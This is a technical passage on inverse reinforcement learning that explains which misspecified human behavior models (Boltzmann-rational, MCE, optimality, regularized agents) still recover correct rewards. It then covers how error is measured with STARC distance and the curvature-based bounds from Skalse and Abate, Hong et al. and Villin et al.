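### A learner with the wrong model

Call the learner's behavior model $f$ and the process that actually produces the behavior $g$. Each turns a reward into a policy, so a person with reward $r$ follows the policy $g(r)$. The learner observes this policy and settles on a reward $\hat r$ that its own model maps to the same policy:

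$$f(\hat r) = g(r).$$

For the distracted commuter in the previous section, $g$ was the MCE model with $\alpha = 20$ and $f$ was the MCE model with $\hat\alpha = 2$.

Write $r_1 \sim r_2$ when two rewards are equivalent under the chosen standard of correctness, so that they have either the same optimal policies or the same ordering of all policies. Skalse and Abate call $f$ robust to misspecification with $g$ if four conditions hold:

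1. If $f(r_1) = g(r_2)$, then $r_1 \sim r_2$.
2. $f$ can produce every policy that $g$ can produce.
3. If $f(r_1) = f(r_2)$, then $r_1 \sim r_2$.
4. $f$ and $g$ are different.

The first condition, which is the most important, requires that any reward the learner might infer be equivalent to the true one. The second ensures that there is a reward to infer. If a learner assumes people always repeat the same choice, for example, no reward can explain a commuter who varies their route. The fourth only ensures that the learner has made a mistake.

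The third condition requires the learner to succeed when its model is right. Skalse and Abate include it because a learner could otherwise pass by luck. Suppose $f$ predicts the same policy for two people who want opposite things. The learner cannot tell from that policy which person it is observing, but the problem would not arise if $g$ happened never to produce that policy.

A model is robust only if all of this holds for every possible reward, so a model that is not robust may still work for most rewards and fail for a few.

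### The composition lemma

One lemma produces all the lists. If $f$ satisfies the third condition, it is robust to $g$ exactly when

$$g = f\circ t$$

for some transformation $t$ that replaces each reward with an equivalent one, provided that $f \circ t$ differs from $f$. In other words, the learner tolerates a demonstrator who behaves as $f$ predicts for someone with a different but equivalent reward.

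To prove this, suppose first that $g = f \circ t$. The learner observes the policy $f(t(r))$ and infers some $\hat r$ with $f(\hat r) = f(t(r))$. By the third condition, $\hat r$ is equivalent to $t(r)$, which is equivalent to $r$, so the inferred reward is correct. Conversely, suppose that $f$ is robust to $g$. For each $r$, pick a reward that $f$ maps to the policy $g(r)$, and call it $t(r)$. Such a reward exists by the second condition, and it is equivalent to $r$ by the first. So $t$ maps each reward to an equivalent one, as required, and $g = f \circ t$ by construction.

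For example, let $t$ double every payoff, which doesn't change the ranking of policies. An MCE agent with $\alpha = 1$ and doubled payoffs behaves like one with $\alpha = 0.5$ and the original payoffs. A learner who assumes $\hat\alpha = 1$ therefore tolerates a true $\alpha$ of 0.5. $t$ may also scale different reward functions by different factors, doubling one and halving another.

To find every mistake a model tolerates, we list the changes to a reward that don't matter under the chosen standard and see how each one changes the predicted policy. Changes that leave the policy the same don't add any tolerated mistakes. A model can therefore tolerate mistakes only if its policies contain more information about the reward than the standard requires. Skalse and Abate's lemma seems to imply that the more of this extra information a policy contains, the more of it can be wrong without harm.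 That would contradict their remark that less ambiguous models should be less robust.

The lemma also implies that if two people with importantly different rewards behave identically under $g$, then no choice of $f$ is robust to $g$. Their behavior doesn't contain the information needed to tell their rewards apart.

### What a Boltzmann-rational learner tolerates

Under the looser standard, the Boltzmann-rational model tolerates many kinds of misspecification. Skalse and Abate prove that it recovers the right optimal policies from exactly those processes that give every action positive probability and make only the optimal actions most likely in each state. A Boltzmann-rational learner always infers that the most likely actions are optimal, so if that is true of the demonstrator, the noise can otherwise take any form. The learner can always fit such behavior because any policy that gives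 every action positive probability is the softmax of some $Q^*$, and every $Q^*$ comes from some reward.

An epsilon-greedy agent belongs to this class because it takes the best action most often. A Boltzmann-rational agent whose $\beta$ changes from state to state also belongs to it. In the previous section, the learner wrongly recommended the direct train because an MCE commuter became careless in a crowded interchange. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational commuter is careless there too, with $\beta = 1$ at home and $\beta = 0.25$ at the interchange. This commuter still takes the connection on 71 percent of mornings, so a Boltzmann-rational learner correctly recommends it.

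A person with a habit belongs to the class only if the habit never leads them to take a worse action more often than the best one. The person who took the worse of two actions 77 percent of the time out of habit therefore doesn't belong to it.

The condition is stricter about ties than it needs to be. Both seats on the direct train are worth 9, so both are optimal. If the commuter sits on the left on 60 percent of trips, the learner infers that only the left seat is optimal, so the inferred reward $\hat r$ doesn't have the same optimal policies as the true reward $r$. But the commuter loses no reward if an app always books the left seat. For an assistant, it is enough that every plan that is optimal under $\hat r$ is also optimal under $r$.

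Under the stricter standard, nearly all of this tolerance disappears. A policy's expected return is a weighted sum of rewards, where the weights are the discounted frequencies with which the policy takes each action in each state. Two reward functions rank all policies alike only if the expected return under one is a positive multiple of the expected return under the other, plus a constant, so only positive scaling, potential shaping and next-state averaging preserve the ordering. Of these, only scaling affects a Boltzmann-rational policy, and multiplying the reward by $c$ has the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ by $c$. By the lemma, a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality recovers the ordering only if the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational, possibly with a different $\beta$.

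Because $c$ can differ between rewards, the true $\beta$ may depend on what the person wants. For example, people who care more about a trip may be more careful throughout it. But $\beta$ must be the same in every state, so the commuter who gets careless at the interchange is excluded this time. The epsilon-greedy agent is excluded too, because we can't tell from its choices how the actions below the best one compare.

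The 2023 version of this theorem also let the learner's assumed $\hat\beta$ depend on the reward, which is too permissive. If the learner assumes that $\hat\beta$ is one divided by the difference in value between two options, it predicts that anyone with a preference chooses the better option 73 percent of the time, however large the difference. No reward can then explain a person who chooses it 90 percent of the time, so the second condition fails. In the 2024 version, Skalse and Abate hold the assumed $\hat\beta$ constant and let only the true $\beta$ vary with the reward.

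### What an MCE learner tolerates

The same argument applies to MCE under the stricter standard. The learner recovers the ordering if and only if the demonstrator follows the MCE model, with any $\alpha$. The 2024 version again fixes the learner's $\hat\alpha$ and allows the true $\alpha$ to depend on the reward.

Skalse and Abate argue that this parallel is no coincidence. If a model ignores the scale of the reward but otherwise changes continuously with it, then shrinking a reward toward zero leaves the predicted policy unchanged. By continuity, that policy must equal the one predicted for a reward of zero. This is true of every reward, so the model predicts the same policy for all of them. A useful continuous model must therefore respond to scale for at least some rewards. The ordering of policies does not depend on scale, so this response is information beyond that ordering, and it usually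 takes the form of tolerance for a wrong strength parameter.

Under the looser standard, the lemma still implies that an MCE learner succeeds exactly when the observed policy is the MCE policy for some reward with the same optimal policies as the true reward. This condition is hard to translate into a description of behavior. Skalse and Abate could not find a more intuitive way to put it and did not state it as a theorem.

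Skalse and Abate (2023) rank MCE between the Boltzmann-rational model and optimality in robustness. I would not read much into this ranking, because the lists of processes that the two softmax models tolerate match one to one. Both models can produce any policy that takes every action with nonzero probability, and both leave the same ambiguity about the reward, so each transformation that preserves the optimal policies gives one tolerated process for each model. The Boltzmann-rational list is easier to describe and contains some familiar kinds of error. Whether it is also more useful depends on which errors people make.

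### Why optimality tolerates nothing

The optimality model is not robust to any mistake under either standard. In the version that Skalse and Abate analyze, the demonstrator takes every optimal action at least sometimes, and the learner uses only which actions occur, not how often. The observed actions then reveal which policies are optimal and nothing else, so the lemma rules out any robustness under the looser standard. If the demonstrator breaks ties, perhaps by always sitting on the left, the learner can't identify the optimal policies even when the model is otherwise right, because it can't distinguish a tie from a preference.

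Under the stricter standard, the model fails the third condition because a finite environment has finitely many possible sets of optimal actions but, in general, infinitely many orderings of policies. Skalse and Abate add one exception in the 2024 paper, an environment with a single state and two actions. The only possible orderings there are that the first action is better, the second is better, or they tie, and the optimal actions show which is true. They reveal nothing beyond that ordering, so the model still tolerates no mistakes.

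A learner that strictly assumes optimal behavior must conclude that the routes are equally good if it sees the commuter take each one now and then. A practical algorithm would probably treat the rarer choices as mistakes, but it would then be using a model of noise, and its robustness would depend on that model.

A Boltzmann-rational learner tolerates the opposite mistake much better. A perfectly optimal commuter gives some actions zero probability, which formally violates the second condition. But Skalse and Abate expect most sensible algorithms to treat such actions as very rare. The learner then still identifies the optimal policies, provided that the commuter splits ties evenly. The inferred gaps between actions would mean little, as we saw with the learner that took the logarithm of zero.

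In the table below, "yes" means the learner succeeds for every reward, and "no" means it can fail for at least one. The entries for confusing the two softmax models assume an environment like the commute, where present choices affect which choices come later.

| Assumed model | True process | Same optimal policies? | Same ordering of all policies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | Boltzmann-rational, different $\beta$ | yes | yes |
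| Boltzmann-rational | Boltzmann-rational, $\beta$ varies by state | yes | no |
| Boltzmann-rational | Epsilon-greedy | yes | no |
| Boltzmann-rational | MCE | no | no |
| MCE | MCE, different $\alpha$ | yes | yes |
| MCE | Boltzmann-rational | no | no |
| Optimality | Anything else | no | no |

### Confusing the two softmax models

The Boltzmann-rational and MCE models make the same predictions when actions do not affect the next state, because the future is then equally good after every action. When actions do affect the next state, assuming the wrong one of the two models can reverse an inferred preference.

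Suppose a traveler chooses between two stations. One train leaves from the first station, and taking it is worth 1. Ten trains leave from the second, each worth 0.5. With no discounting, the best plan is to go to the first station. An MCE traveler with $\alpha = 1$ gives the stations soft values of

$$\log e^{1} = 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \log\big(10\,e^{0.5}\big) = 0.5 + \log 10 \approx 2.80,$$

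and so goes to the second station about 86 percent of the time.

A Boltzmann-rational learner with $\hat\beta = 1$ attributes this entirely to the value of the trains. It infers that the second station is better by 1.80, when it is worse by 0.5. Another value of $\hat\beta$ would change the size of the inferred advantage but not its sign. An app that uses this reward would send the traveler to the second station every day, where the payoff is 0.5 instead of 1.

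Whether the extra $\log 10$ reflects a taste for having options depends on how we count actions. The theorems assume that every state has the same set of actions, so to fit the example to them, we can put ten trains at the first station too, nine of which go somewhere terrible. The traveler must then be careful at the first station but can board any train at the second. If all ten trains at the first station were worth 1, that station would receive the same bonus as the second, and the traveler would choose it 62 percent of the time. So when nine of them are bad, the MCE traveler is avoiding a place where mistakes end badly. With less noise, the risk of a mistake matters less, and below an $\alpha$ of about 0.22 the traveler usually goes to the first station.

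The original commute had the same structure, so a learner that assumed Boltzmann-rational behavior would infer from the MCE commuter with $\alpha = 2$ that the direct train was better.

The error must also occur in the other direction. Skalse and Abate prove that if two models can produce the same set of policies and one is robust to the other, then the reverse holds too. Since the Boltzmann-rational model is not robust to MCE, MCE cannot be robust to the Boltzmann-rational model. For example, suppose the single train is worth 0.5 and each of the ten trains is worth 1. A Boltzmann-rational traveler with $\beta = 1$ goes to the second station 62 percent of the time. Under MCE with $\hat\alpha = 1$, a traveler who likes all the trains equally goes there 10 times out of 11. The Boltzmann-rational traveler goes less often, so the MCE learner infers that the single train is better by 1.80.

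The Boltzmann-rational model accommodates many kinds of noise in people who choose as though they will act perfectly from the next step on. It can fail when people anticipate their own later mistakes. For example, someone who knows they get distracted might choose a route where mistakes do less harm, which seems to me common and sensible.

### Habits and other regularizers

Skalse and Abate leave other regularizers for future work, but we can apply their lemma to the wider family of regularized agents.

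A wrong reference policy is never tolerated, even under the looser standard. A person who is indifferent to everything simply follows their habit $\mu$, and every policy is optimal for them. A learner that assumes a different habit $\hat\mu$ would expect an indifferent person to follow $\hat\mu$, so it must infer some preference to explain the difference. The inferred reward then wrongly makes some policies better than others. This holds in any environment and however close $\hat\mu$ is to $\mu$, although a small difference may cause only a small error.

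If the regularizer makes the agent take every action with positive probability, and the policy therefore determines the reward up to shaping, the reasoning for MCE carries over, so under the stricter standard the learner tolerates a wrong $\alpha$ and nothing else. If the agent can give actions zero probability, even that tolerance is no longer guaranteed. The quadratic agent that always took the best of three actions would have done the same if the values of the other two were swapped. The two rewards order policies differently, so the model fails the third condition. The correctly rescaled reward still fits the behavior, but so do others that misrank the actions the agent never takes.

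### What the guarantees assume

The theorems assume the learner has unlimited data and knows the demonstrator's policy exactly. The learner must also know the discount factor and the transition probabilities, because the guarantees do not cover errors in either. The standards are all-or-nothing, so a "no" in the table can mean anything from a slight misordering of two nearly equal policies to a complete reversal.

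Skalse and Abate show that under both standards the results are the same whichever of the fitting rewards the learner picks, because a robust model makes all of them equivalent to the true reward. This reasoning no longer applies if the learner accepts a worse fit to get a simpler reward.

An exact fit may also be impossible if the learner considers only certain rewards. Skalse and Abate state that robustness carries over to any restricted class of rewards, as long as $f$ and $g$ still differ on it. Their proof wrongly assumes that if $f$ can produce every policy that $g$ can, it still can when both are restricted to the smaller class. If the learner confines payoffs to a fixed range, for example, the rescaled reward may fall outside it, as it did for the distracted commuter. Normalizing all rewards to the same size causes the same problem. A wrong $\alpha$ or $\beta$ is harmless if the class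 contains every positive multiple of each of its rewards. Rewards that are a weighted sum of features, a common choice, meet this condition.

Restricting the rewards to a smaller class does not add many tolerated processes either. For a Boltzmann-rational learner to recover the ordering on that class, the demonstrator must still behave, for each reward in the class, like a Boltzmann-rational agent with some $\beta$.

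For other kinds of noise, closure under rescaling is not enough. Suppose a commuter cares only about travel time and picks the faster of two trips 90 percent of the time, however large the difference. This is an epsilon-greedy agent, which a Boltzmann-rational learner should tolerate under the looser standard. But suppose the learner assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of minutes saved and points of comfort, and fits the weights by maximum likelihood with $\hat\beta = 1$. The commuter faces three kinds of choice:

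| Share of choices | Time saved by the faster trip | Comfort of the faster trip |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 60 minutes | the same |
| 25% | 1 minute | 5 points better |
| 50% | 1 minute | 1 point worse |

The commuter makes mistakes even when an hour is at stake, so the learner has to give each minute a low weight. That weight is too low to explain why the commuter so reliably picks trips that are one minute faster. The learner can explain this reliability in the second kind of choice by giving comfort a positive weight, but that makes the fit worse in the third. The best compromise is about 0.040 per minute and 0.19 per point of comfort. The learner therefore infers that a point of comfort is worth more than four minutes, although the commuter doesn't care about comfort, and it recommends the slower trip in half of all choices. If it had learned a separate reward for each trip in each kind of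 choice, it would have fitted the behavior exactly and recommended the faster trip every time.

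## How large the error can become

The tolerance theorems only separate acceptable errors from unacceptable ones. Measuring the size of an error requires a distance between the true reward and the inferred one. Researchers disagree about which distance to use, and a wrong temperature is harmless under one distance but causes a large error under another.

### A distance that ignores scale and shaping

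Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, give two reasons not to measure the difference between two rewards by Euclidean distance (the square root of the summed squared differences). First, multiplying every payoff by a large positive number can move a reward arbitrarily far without changing how it orders policies. Second, a reward that favors X over Y by 0.001 is very close to one that favors Y over X by 0.001, although the two order all policies in opposite ways.

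They use the STARC distance instead, which *STARC* (2023) introduced. The calculation has three steps:

1. Among all rewards that differ from $r$ only by potential shaping and next-state averaging, take the one with the smallest Euclidean length. Call it the canonical reward.
2. Divide the canonical reward by its length, so that the result has length 1. If the length is zero, leave it alone.
3. Do the same for $\hat r$, take the Euclidean distance between the two results, and halve it.

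The first step removes the ambiguity that behavior can't resolve, and the second removes the scale.

In a single choice, shaping can only add the same number to every option, so the first step subtracts the average. The quadratic agent from earlier had true values of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, and a Shannon learner inferred 1.79, 1.10 and 0. Subtracting the averages gives (0.27, −0.03, −0.23) for the true values and (0.83, 0.14, −0.96) for the inferred ones. Scaled to length 1, these become (0.75, −0.09, −0.66) and (0.65, 0.11, −0.75), and half the distance between them is 0.12.

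A distance of 0 means that the two rewards order all policies alike, and 1 means that they order them in exactly opposite ways. Complete indifference is 0.5 away from any real preference. Two canonical rewards at right angles, which have nothing to do with each other, are 0.71 apart. (Skalse and Abate put this last figure at about 0.5, but their definition gives half the square root of 2.)

The distance also limits how much harm the inferred reward can do. Suppose an app switches policies because $\hat r$ ranks the new one at least as high as the old one. *STARC* proves that the app's largest possible loss under $r$, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, is between $L$ and $U$ times the distance, where the constants $L$ and $U$ don't depend on the two rewards. Any other measure with both a lower and an upper bound of this kind agrees with STARC up to constant factors.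 EPIC, an older and more popular distance, has neither bound.

In the example with the quadratic agent, the worst switch is from a gamble to getting the middle option for certain. The gamble gives the best option with probability 0.61 and the worst option otherwise. The two have equal expected inferred reward, but the switch lowers the expected true reward by 0.107, or 21 percent of the full range. An app that took the best option would lose nothing, because the learner identified that option correctly. The STARC distance therefore describes the worst comparison an app could make, which the app may never face.

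### How the three mistakes compare

Skalse and Abate point out that a wrong $\alpha$ or $\beta$ gives a STARC distance of exactly zero, however wrong it is. The learner infers a rescaled reward, and the second step of computing the distance removes the scale. The distance therefore doesn't measure harms that come from scale, such as giving a noisy person's preferences too little weight in a sum. But if the discount factor or the transition probabilities are even slightly wrong, no distance below 0.5 can be guaranteed.

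When the regularizer or reference policy is wrong, the STARC distance between the true and inferred rewards depends on how strong the person's preferences are. The table gives this distance for three kinds of learner when a person with $\alpha = 1$ chooses among three equally spaced options. In the second row, the person is a Shannon agent and the learner assumes the quadratic regularizer. In the third, the person habitually favors the middle option, with a default policy of (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), and the learner assumes no habit.

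| Learner's mistake | Values 0.2, 0.1, 0 | Values 2, 1, 0 | Values 20, 10, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong strength | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong regularizer | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| Wrong reference policy | 0.65 | 0.28 | 0.03 |

The two kinds of error change in opposite directions as preferences get stronger. When preferences are weak, all three probabilities are close to one third. The logarithm is almost a straight line over such a narrow range, so applying the wrong function to the probabilities does little more than rescale the reward. When preferences are strong, the person almost always takes the best option, and the quadratic learner infers nearly equal rewards for the other two.

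The habit's extra term, $\alpha\log(\mu/\hat\mu)$ before rescaling, outweighs a weak preference but barely affects a strong one. In the first two columns, the middle option wrongly receives the highest inferred reward.

"Weak" and "strong" here are relative to $\alpha$, so a very noisy person may care a lot about a choice and still belong in the first column.

A graded version of the composition lemma turns this into a rule. Skalse and Abate prove that a Boltzmann-rational or MCE learner infers a reward within a distance $\epsilon$ of the true one for exactly those demonstrators who behave as its model predicts for some reward within $\epsilon$ of their own. The distance is the sine of half the angle between the two canonical rewards, so a distance of 0.1 corresponds to an angle of about 11.5 degrees. Changing the canonical reward by a fifth of its length can't turn it by more than that.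 (The condition in the paper allows only half as large a change, apparently because the proof leaves out the halving in the third step.) A wrong reference policy therefore causes an error of at most 0.1 if its extra term, in canonical form, is no more than a fifth as long as the canonical reward.

The rule helps only if we know roughly how strong the person's preferences are. If the person is close enough to indifferent, even a tiny habit is larger than the reward.

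### Similar behavior, opposite rewards

Skalse and Abate prove that even if a behavior model's predictions are always close to what people actually do, the inferred reward may not be close to the true one. This holds for every continuous behavior model, including both softmax models.

Their argument starts with two rewards that are more than $\epsilon$ apart, but for which the learner's model predicts policies that differ by no more than $\delta$. The true process could swap these two policies and agree with the model for all other rewards. It would then never differ from the model by more than $\delta$, yet the learner would infer the second reward for a person who has the first. A small error in behavior therefore guarantees a small error in reward only if the model always predicts clearly different policies for clearly different rewards.

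No continuous model does this. Someone who prefers X to Y by 0.02 chooses X 50.5 percent of the time at $\beta = 1$, and someone with the opposite preference chooses it 49.5 percent of the time. The two rewards are at the maximum distance of 1, and we can bring the policies as close together as we like by shrinking both preferences. The theorem covers every $\epsilon$ below 1 and every positive $\delta$.

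Preferences that weak may be rare, but Skalse and Abate show that the learner can't exclude them by considering only rewards above a minimum Euclidean length. Potential shaping can make a reward as long as we like without affecting behavior, so a very long reward can still express almost no preference between policies.

Setting a minimum length for the canonical reward excludes these examples, because the first step removes the shaping. But the guarantee can still fail when preferences are very strong. Two people who value three options at (20, 10, 0) and (20, 0, 10) both choose the first more than 99.99 percent of the time at $\beta = 1$, but their rewards are 0.5 apart. If the canonical reward's length has both a minimum and a maximum, a standard compactness argument restores the guarantee for the two softmax models. For every $\epsilon$, some $\delta$ works, although it may be very small.

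I read the theorem as a warning about demonstrators who are nearly indifferent or nearly perfect. Neither kind is unusual, because IRL researchers often seek out experts, who are nearly perfect, and most people are nearly indifferent about many of their everyday choices.

Two regularizers can also predict almost the same behavior but imply very different rewards. Take a Shannon agent with $\alpha = 1$ and values of 20, 10 and 0, who also picks at random once in a thousand choices. In a single choice, this agent is still a regularized agent, with a regularizer that differs slightly from Shannon entropy. The random choices change no probability by more than 0.1 percentage points. But a learner who assumes Shannon entropy infers values of 8.0, 0.13 and 0, so an option halfway between best and worst appears almost as bad as the worst. The STARC distance between the true and inferred rewards is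 0.25.

### A bound that depends on curvature

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. They describe the reward by parameters $\theta$, such as feature weights, and measure the error as the squared Euclidean distance between the true and inferred parameters.

For any environment with continuous actions, any assumed model and any dataset, there is a demonstrator whose behavior is arbitrarily close to the assumed model in every state and for every reward, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward exceeds half its largest possible value. Each action in the dataset is the one this demonstrator is most likely to take, so the dataset isn't atypical by the usual standard.

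In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, preferring low numbers when $\theta$ is near 0 and high numbers when it is near 1. The person behaves exactly as the learner assumes unless $\theta$ is below 0.001, when they choose numbers in a tiny interval around one particular action a billion times more readily than the model predicts. If that action is 1 and the learner observes it, the learner infers a $\theta$ near 1 when the truth is near 0. In effect, the person's reference policy has a very narrow spike, but the learner assumes it is flat.

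The spike has to be very thin for the behavior to stay close to the model. It can contain only about one choice in 2,000 if the KL divergence is to stay below 0.01. A dataset made up entirely of such choices would almost never occur, even though each of them sits at the peak of the density, so Hong and colleagues think the scenario is unlikely in practice. This reasoning doesn't apply to Skalse and Abate's theorem, which doesn't depend on unlucky data because the learner knows the policy exactly.

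The good news is a bound on the error:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\hat\theta-\theta\|^2\big]\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|s;\theta)\,\|\,\hat\pi(\cdot|s;\theta)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\pi(\cdot|s;\theta)$ is what the person does, and $\hat\pi(\cdot|s;\theta)$ is what the learner's model predicts for someone with the same true reward. The average is over the states the person visits. The right-hand side is proportional to the divergence, so it shrinks as the behavior model improves.

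The constant $c$ comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity. Under this assumption, the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of the reward parameters, curves downward everywhere at least as sharply as a parabola with second derivative $-c$.

The proof of the bound assumes unlimited data. The learner picks $\hat\theta$ to minimize the average of $-\log\hat\pi(a|s;\theta)$ over the observed actions. Because this loss has curvature of at least $c$, its value at the true $\theta$ exceeds the minimum by at least $\frac{c}{2}\|\hat\theta-\theta\|^2$. This excess also equals the divergence between the person's behavior and the model's prediction at $\theta$, minus the divergence at $\hat\theta$. The second divergence can't be negative, so the excess is at most the first. Therefore $\|\hat\theta-\theta\|^2$ is at most $2/c$ times the divergence at $\theta$.

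This argument requires only the learner's model to be log-concave. Hong and colleagues assume that the true process is log-concave too, and their proof drops a term that could be negative, but the bound still holds. They also assume that the right model would recover $\theta$ from the data, so the bound doesn't include ordinary sampling error.

### When the curvature runs out

The assumption is that once an action becomes less attractive as a parameter rises, it must not become attractive again as the parameter rises further. Hong and colleagues illustrate this with ice cream. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, raising the reward for chocolate should never make them prefer vanilla.

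The paper's counterexample is a small grid in which the value of going up is the larger of $\theta$ and $10-\theta$. Going up is the best move when $\theta$ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. If the learner often sees the person go up, a low $\theta$ and a high $\theta$ explain this equally well, so the likelihood has two peaks. A slight change in behavior can then change which peak is higher, from the one at one end of the range to the one at the other.

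Even when log-concavity holds, $c$ may be tiny. In a choice between two options at $\hat\alpha = 1$, the curvature is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of either option. The factor $2/c$ is about 10 if the learner allows preferences of up to 1 in either direction, about 44 for preferences of up to 3, and about 44,000 for preferences of up to 10. The bound is weakest for nearly perfect demonstrators, who were also a problem in the previous theorem.

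As stated, the assumption is also very demanding when there are many parameters. It must hold in every state, so each choice has to be informative about every parameter. When the values of $n$ actions are linear in the parameters, the softmax over those actions has curvature in at most $n-1$ directions, so the condition fails with $n$ or more parameters. The short proof above needs the condition to hold only for the curvature averaged over states, which is much easier to satisfy. But the average still has no curvature in directions that correspond to potential shaping, so the learner must first restrict the rewards enough to exclude shaping.

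Hong and colleagues handle this by assuming that a single reward fits best. Skalse and Abate object that real problems usually violate this assumption, and they call strong log-concavity an opaque condition that the earlier paper leaves mostly unexamined. The second complaint is a little harsh, since Hong and colleagues explain the condition, give a case where it fails, and warn that trusting the bound outside its conditions could lead to catastrophically bad inferences. Hong and colleagues also simulated several biases, including short-sightedness and false beliefs about the dynamics, and found that small divergences came with small reward errors. But each simulation inferred only one unknown number, which is the easiest case for log-concavity.

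### Which measure of error is right?

The two papers measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. Suppose a learner assumes a strength of $\hat\alpha = 1$ and no habit, and watches two people choose between X and Y. The first person has a strength of 2. The second has a slight habit of choosing Y, with a default probability of 55 percent.

| | First person: wrong strength | Second person: wrong reference policy |
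|---|---|---|
| True preference for X | 2 | 0.1 |
| Inferred preference for X | 1 | −0.1 |
| KL divergence from the model | 0.083 | 0.005 |
| Squared error | 1 | 0.04 |
| STARC distance | 0 | 1 |

The first mistake has 25 times the squared error of the second, but its STARC distance is zero, while the second mistake has the largest STARC distance possible. The second person behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, and the parameter error is small, as Hong and colleagues' bound guarantees, but the inferred preference is backward.

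If an app only has to choose between X and Y for each person, STARC is the better measure, because the app always gives the first person the right option and the second person the wrong one. The Euclidean measure also shows that the second person loses only 0.1, but that figure depends on $\alpha$ really being 1. Someone with $\alpha = 100$, the same habit and a preference of 10 would behave identically and lose 10 from the same reversal.

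Hong and colleagues compare parameters because people infer rewards to use them in new environments, and some environments can magnify any small disagreement between two rewards. They argue that nobody can bound the loss in performance without knowing the environment, so they bound the error in the reward itself. STARC metrics don't solve this problem, because they compare rewards under one set of transition probabilities and one discount factor. Hong and colleagues concede that their measure assumes rewards change smoothly with their parameters, and they suggest more robust measures for future work. *STARC* describes its metrics as "essentially a complete answer" to the measurement question, but also mentions weaker criteria as a possible direction.

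The Euclidean measure makes more sense when something fixes the scale of the reward. In the grid simulations of Hong and colleagues, a goal is worth an unknown $\theta$, a safer waypoint is worth 1, and lava is worth 0. The learner can't halve all three payoffs to make up for a wrong temperature, because the values of the waypoint and the lava are fixed.

In such a setting, a wrong temperature can change the best plan. Suppose $\theta$ is 3 and a person with $\beta = 1$ chooses between reaching the goal for certain and reaching the waypoint for certain. They choose the goal 88 percent of the time. A learner that assumes $\hat\beta = 2$ explains this with a reward gap of 1 instead of 2, so it infers that the goal is worth 2. Now suppose an attempt to reach the goal succeeds 40 percent of the time and otherwise ends in lava. Under the true reward the attempt is worth 1.2, which beats the waypoint's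 1. Under the inferred reward it is worth 0.8, so an app using that reward would choose the waypoint.

### The quadratic cost of a wrong temperature

Villin and colleagues put a price on a wrong temperature by asking how well the learned reward performs. They let the learner reuse the inferred reward at the strength it assumed, and they judge the result by the true reward plus the entropy bonus at that same strength. Apart from estimation error, the shortfall is at most

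$$\Big(\frac{\beta}{\hat\beta}-1\Big)^2 \times \text{curvature},$$

where $\beta$ is the person's inverse temperature and $\hat\beta$ the assumed one.

To see where the square comes from, let $V^*(r)$ be the best achievable total of reward and entropy bonus when the reward is $r$. For any fixed policy, its total is a straight line as a function of $r$, and $V^*$ is the maximum of these lines, so it is convex. A learner with the wrong temperature infers $\hat r = (\beta/\hat\beta)\,r$. The line for the policy that is optimal for $\hat r$ touches $V^*$ at $\hat r$, so that policy's shortfall under the true reward is the gap at $r$ between $V^*$ and its tangent at $\hat r$.

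Near the point of contact, such a gap is half the curvature times the squared distance. Here the distance is $(\beta/\hat\beta - 1)$ times $r$, which gives the formula with an extra factor of one half. Because the curvature may vary between $\hat r$ and $r$, Villin and colleagues replace the half with 1, which suffices if the mismatch is small enough.

In a single choice, the curvature term is $\hat\beta$ times the variance of the reward under the regularized optimal policy. If two options differ in reward by 1 and the learner assumes $\hat\beta = 1$, the variance is 0.197. A 10 percent mismatch then causes a loss of at most 0.0020, and a 50 percent mismatch causes a loss of at most 0.049.

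| $\beta/\hat\beta$ | Bound on the shortfall | Actual shortfall | Change in reward alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.049 | 0.028 | −0.109 |
| 0.9 | 0.0020 | 0.0010 | −0.020 |
| 1.1 | 0.0020 | 0.0010 | +0.019 |
| 1.5 | 0.049 | 0.021 | +0.087 |

The learned policy performs worse than the optimal one even though the inferred reward orders all policies correctly. Performance includes the entropy bonus, and the learned policy strikes the wrong balance between reward and randomness. In the last two rows, where the person is more consistent than the learner assumed, the learned policy collects more reward than the optimal one and performs worse only because it is less random.

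In the first two rows, the entropy bonus offsets most of the lost reward. When the person is 10 percent less consistent than assumed, the policy loses 0.020 in reward, ten times the bound. The loss in reward alone is roughly proportional to the mismatch, so halving the mismatch halves the loss instead of quartering it. An app meant to help would ignore the entropy bonus and pick the better option every time in all four rows.

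The first of the bound's two conditions is that the rescaled reward must be among those the learner considers. Villin and colleagues limit the length of the parameter vector. For example, if the limit is 1 and the true vector has a length of 0.8, the bound no longer applies once the person is more than 25 percent more consistent than assumed.

The second condition is that the mismatch must be small, and extremely small in long tasks. The permitted error in the parameters shrinks with the assumed inverse temperature and with the square of the number of steps. In the paper's experiments, the inverse temperature is 20 and each demonstration lasts 100 steps. For a reward whose identifiable part has length 1, the condition allows a mismatch of only about 0.0005 percent. We could drop the condition and use the largest curvature the paper allows for, but a 10 percent mismatch would then give a bound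 of 1,000 in a task where the total reward can't exceed 100. The quadratic formula describes small errors well, but it doesn't guarantee that a 10 percent error has little effect in a realistic task.

For an MCE learner, the shortfall in this analysis equals $\hat\alpha$ times the KL divergence between the person's behavior and the model's prediction, summed over the steps of the task. It is therefore closely related to the divergence that Hong and colleagues use. They show that a small divergence implies nearly right parameters, which requires the curvature to be large enough. Villin and colleagues show the converse, that nearly right parameters imply a small divergence, which requires the curvature not to be too large.

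The argument of Villin and colleagues also extends to a wrong reference policy. It requires the person to behave, in every environment, as the model predicts for one slightly different reward. A habit meets this requirement if it stays the same across environments and the reward features can express it, because it then always adds the same $\hat\alpha\log(\mu/\hat\mu)$ to the inferred reward. For the person with the slight habit of choosing Y, the bound is 0.010 and the actual shortfall is 0.005. Both are small even though the learner has the preference backward, because a policy that reuses the inferred reward at the assumed strength reproduces the person's behavior.

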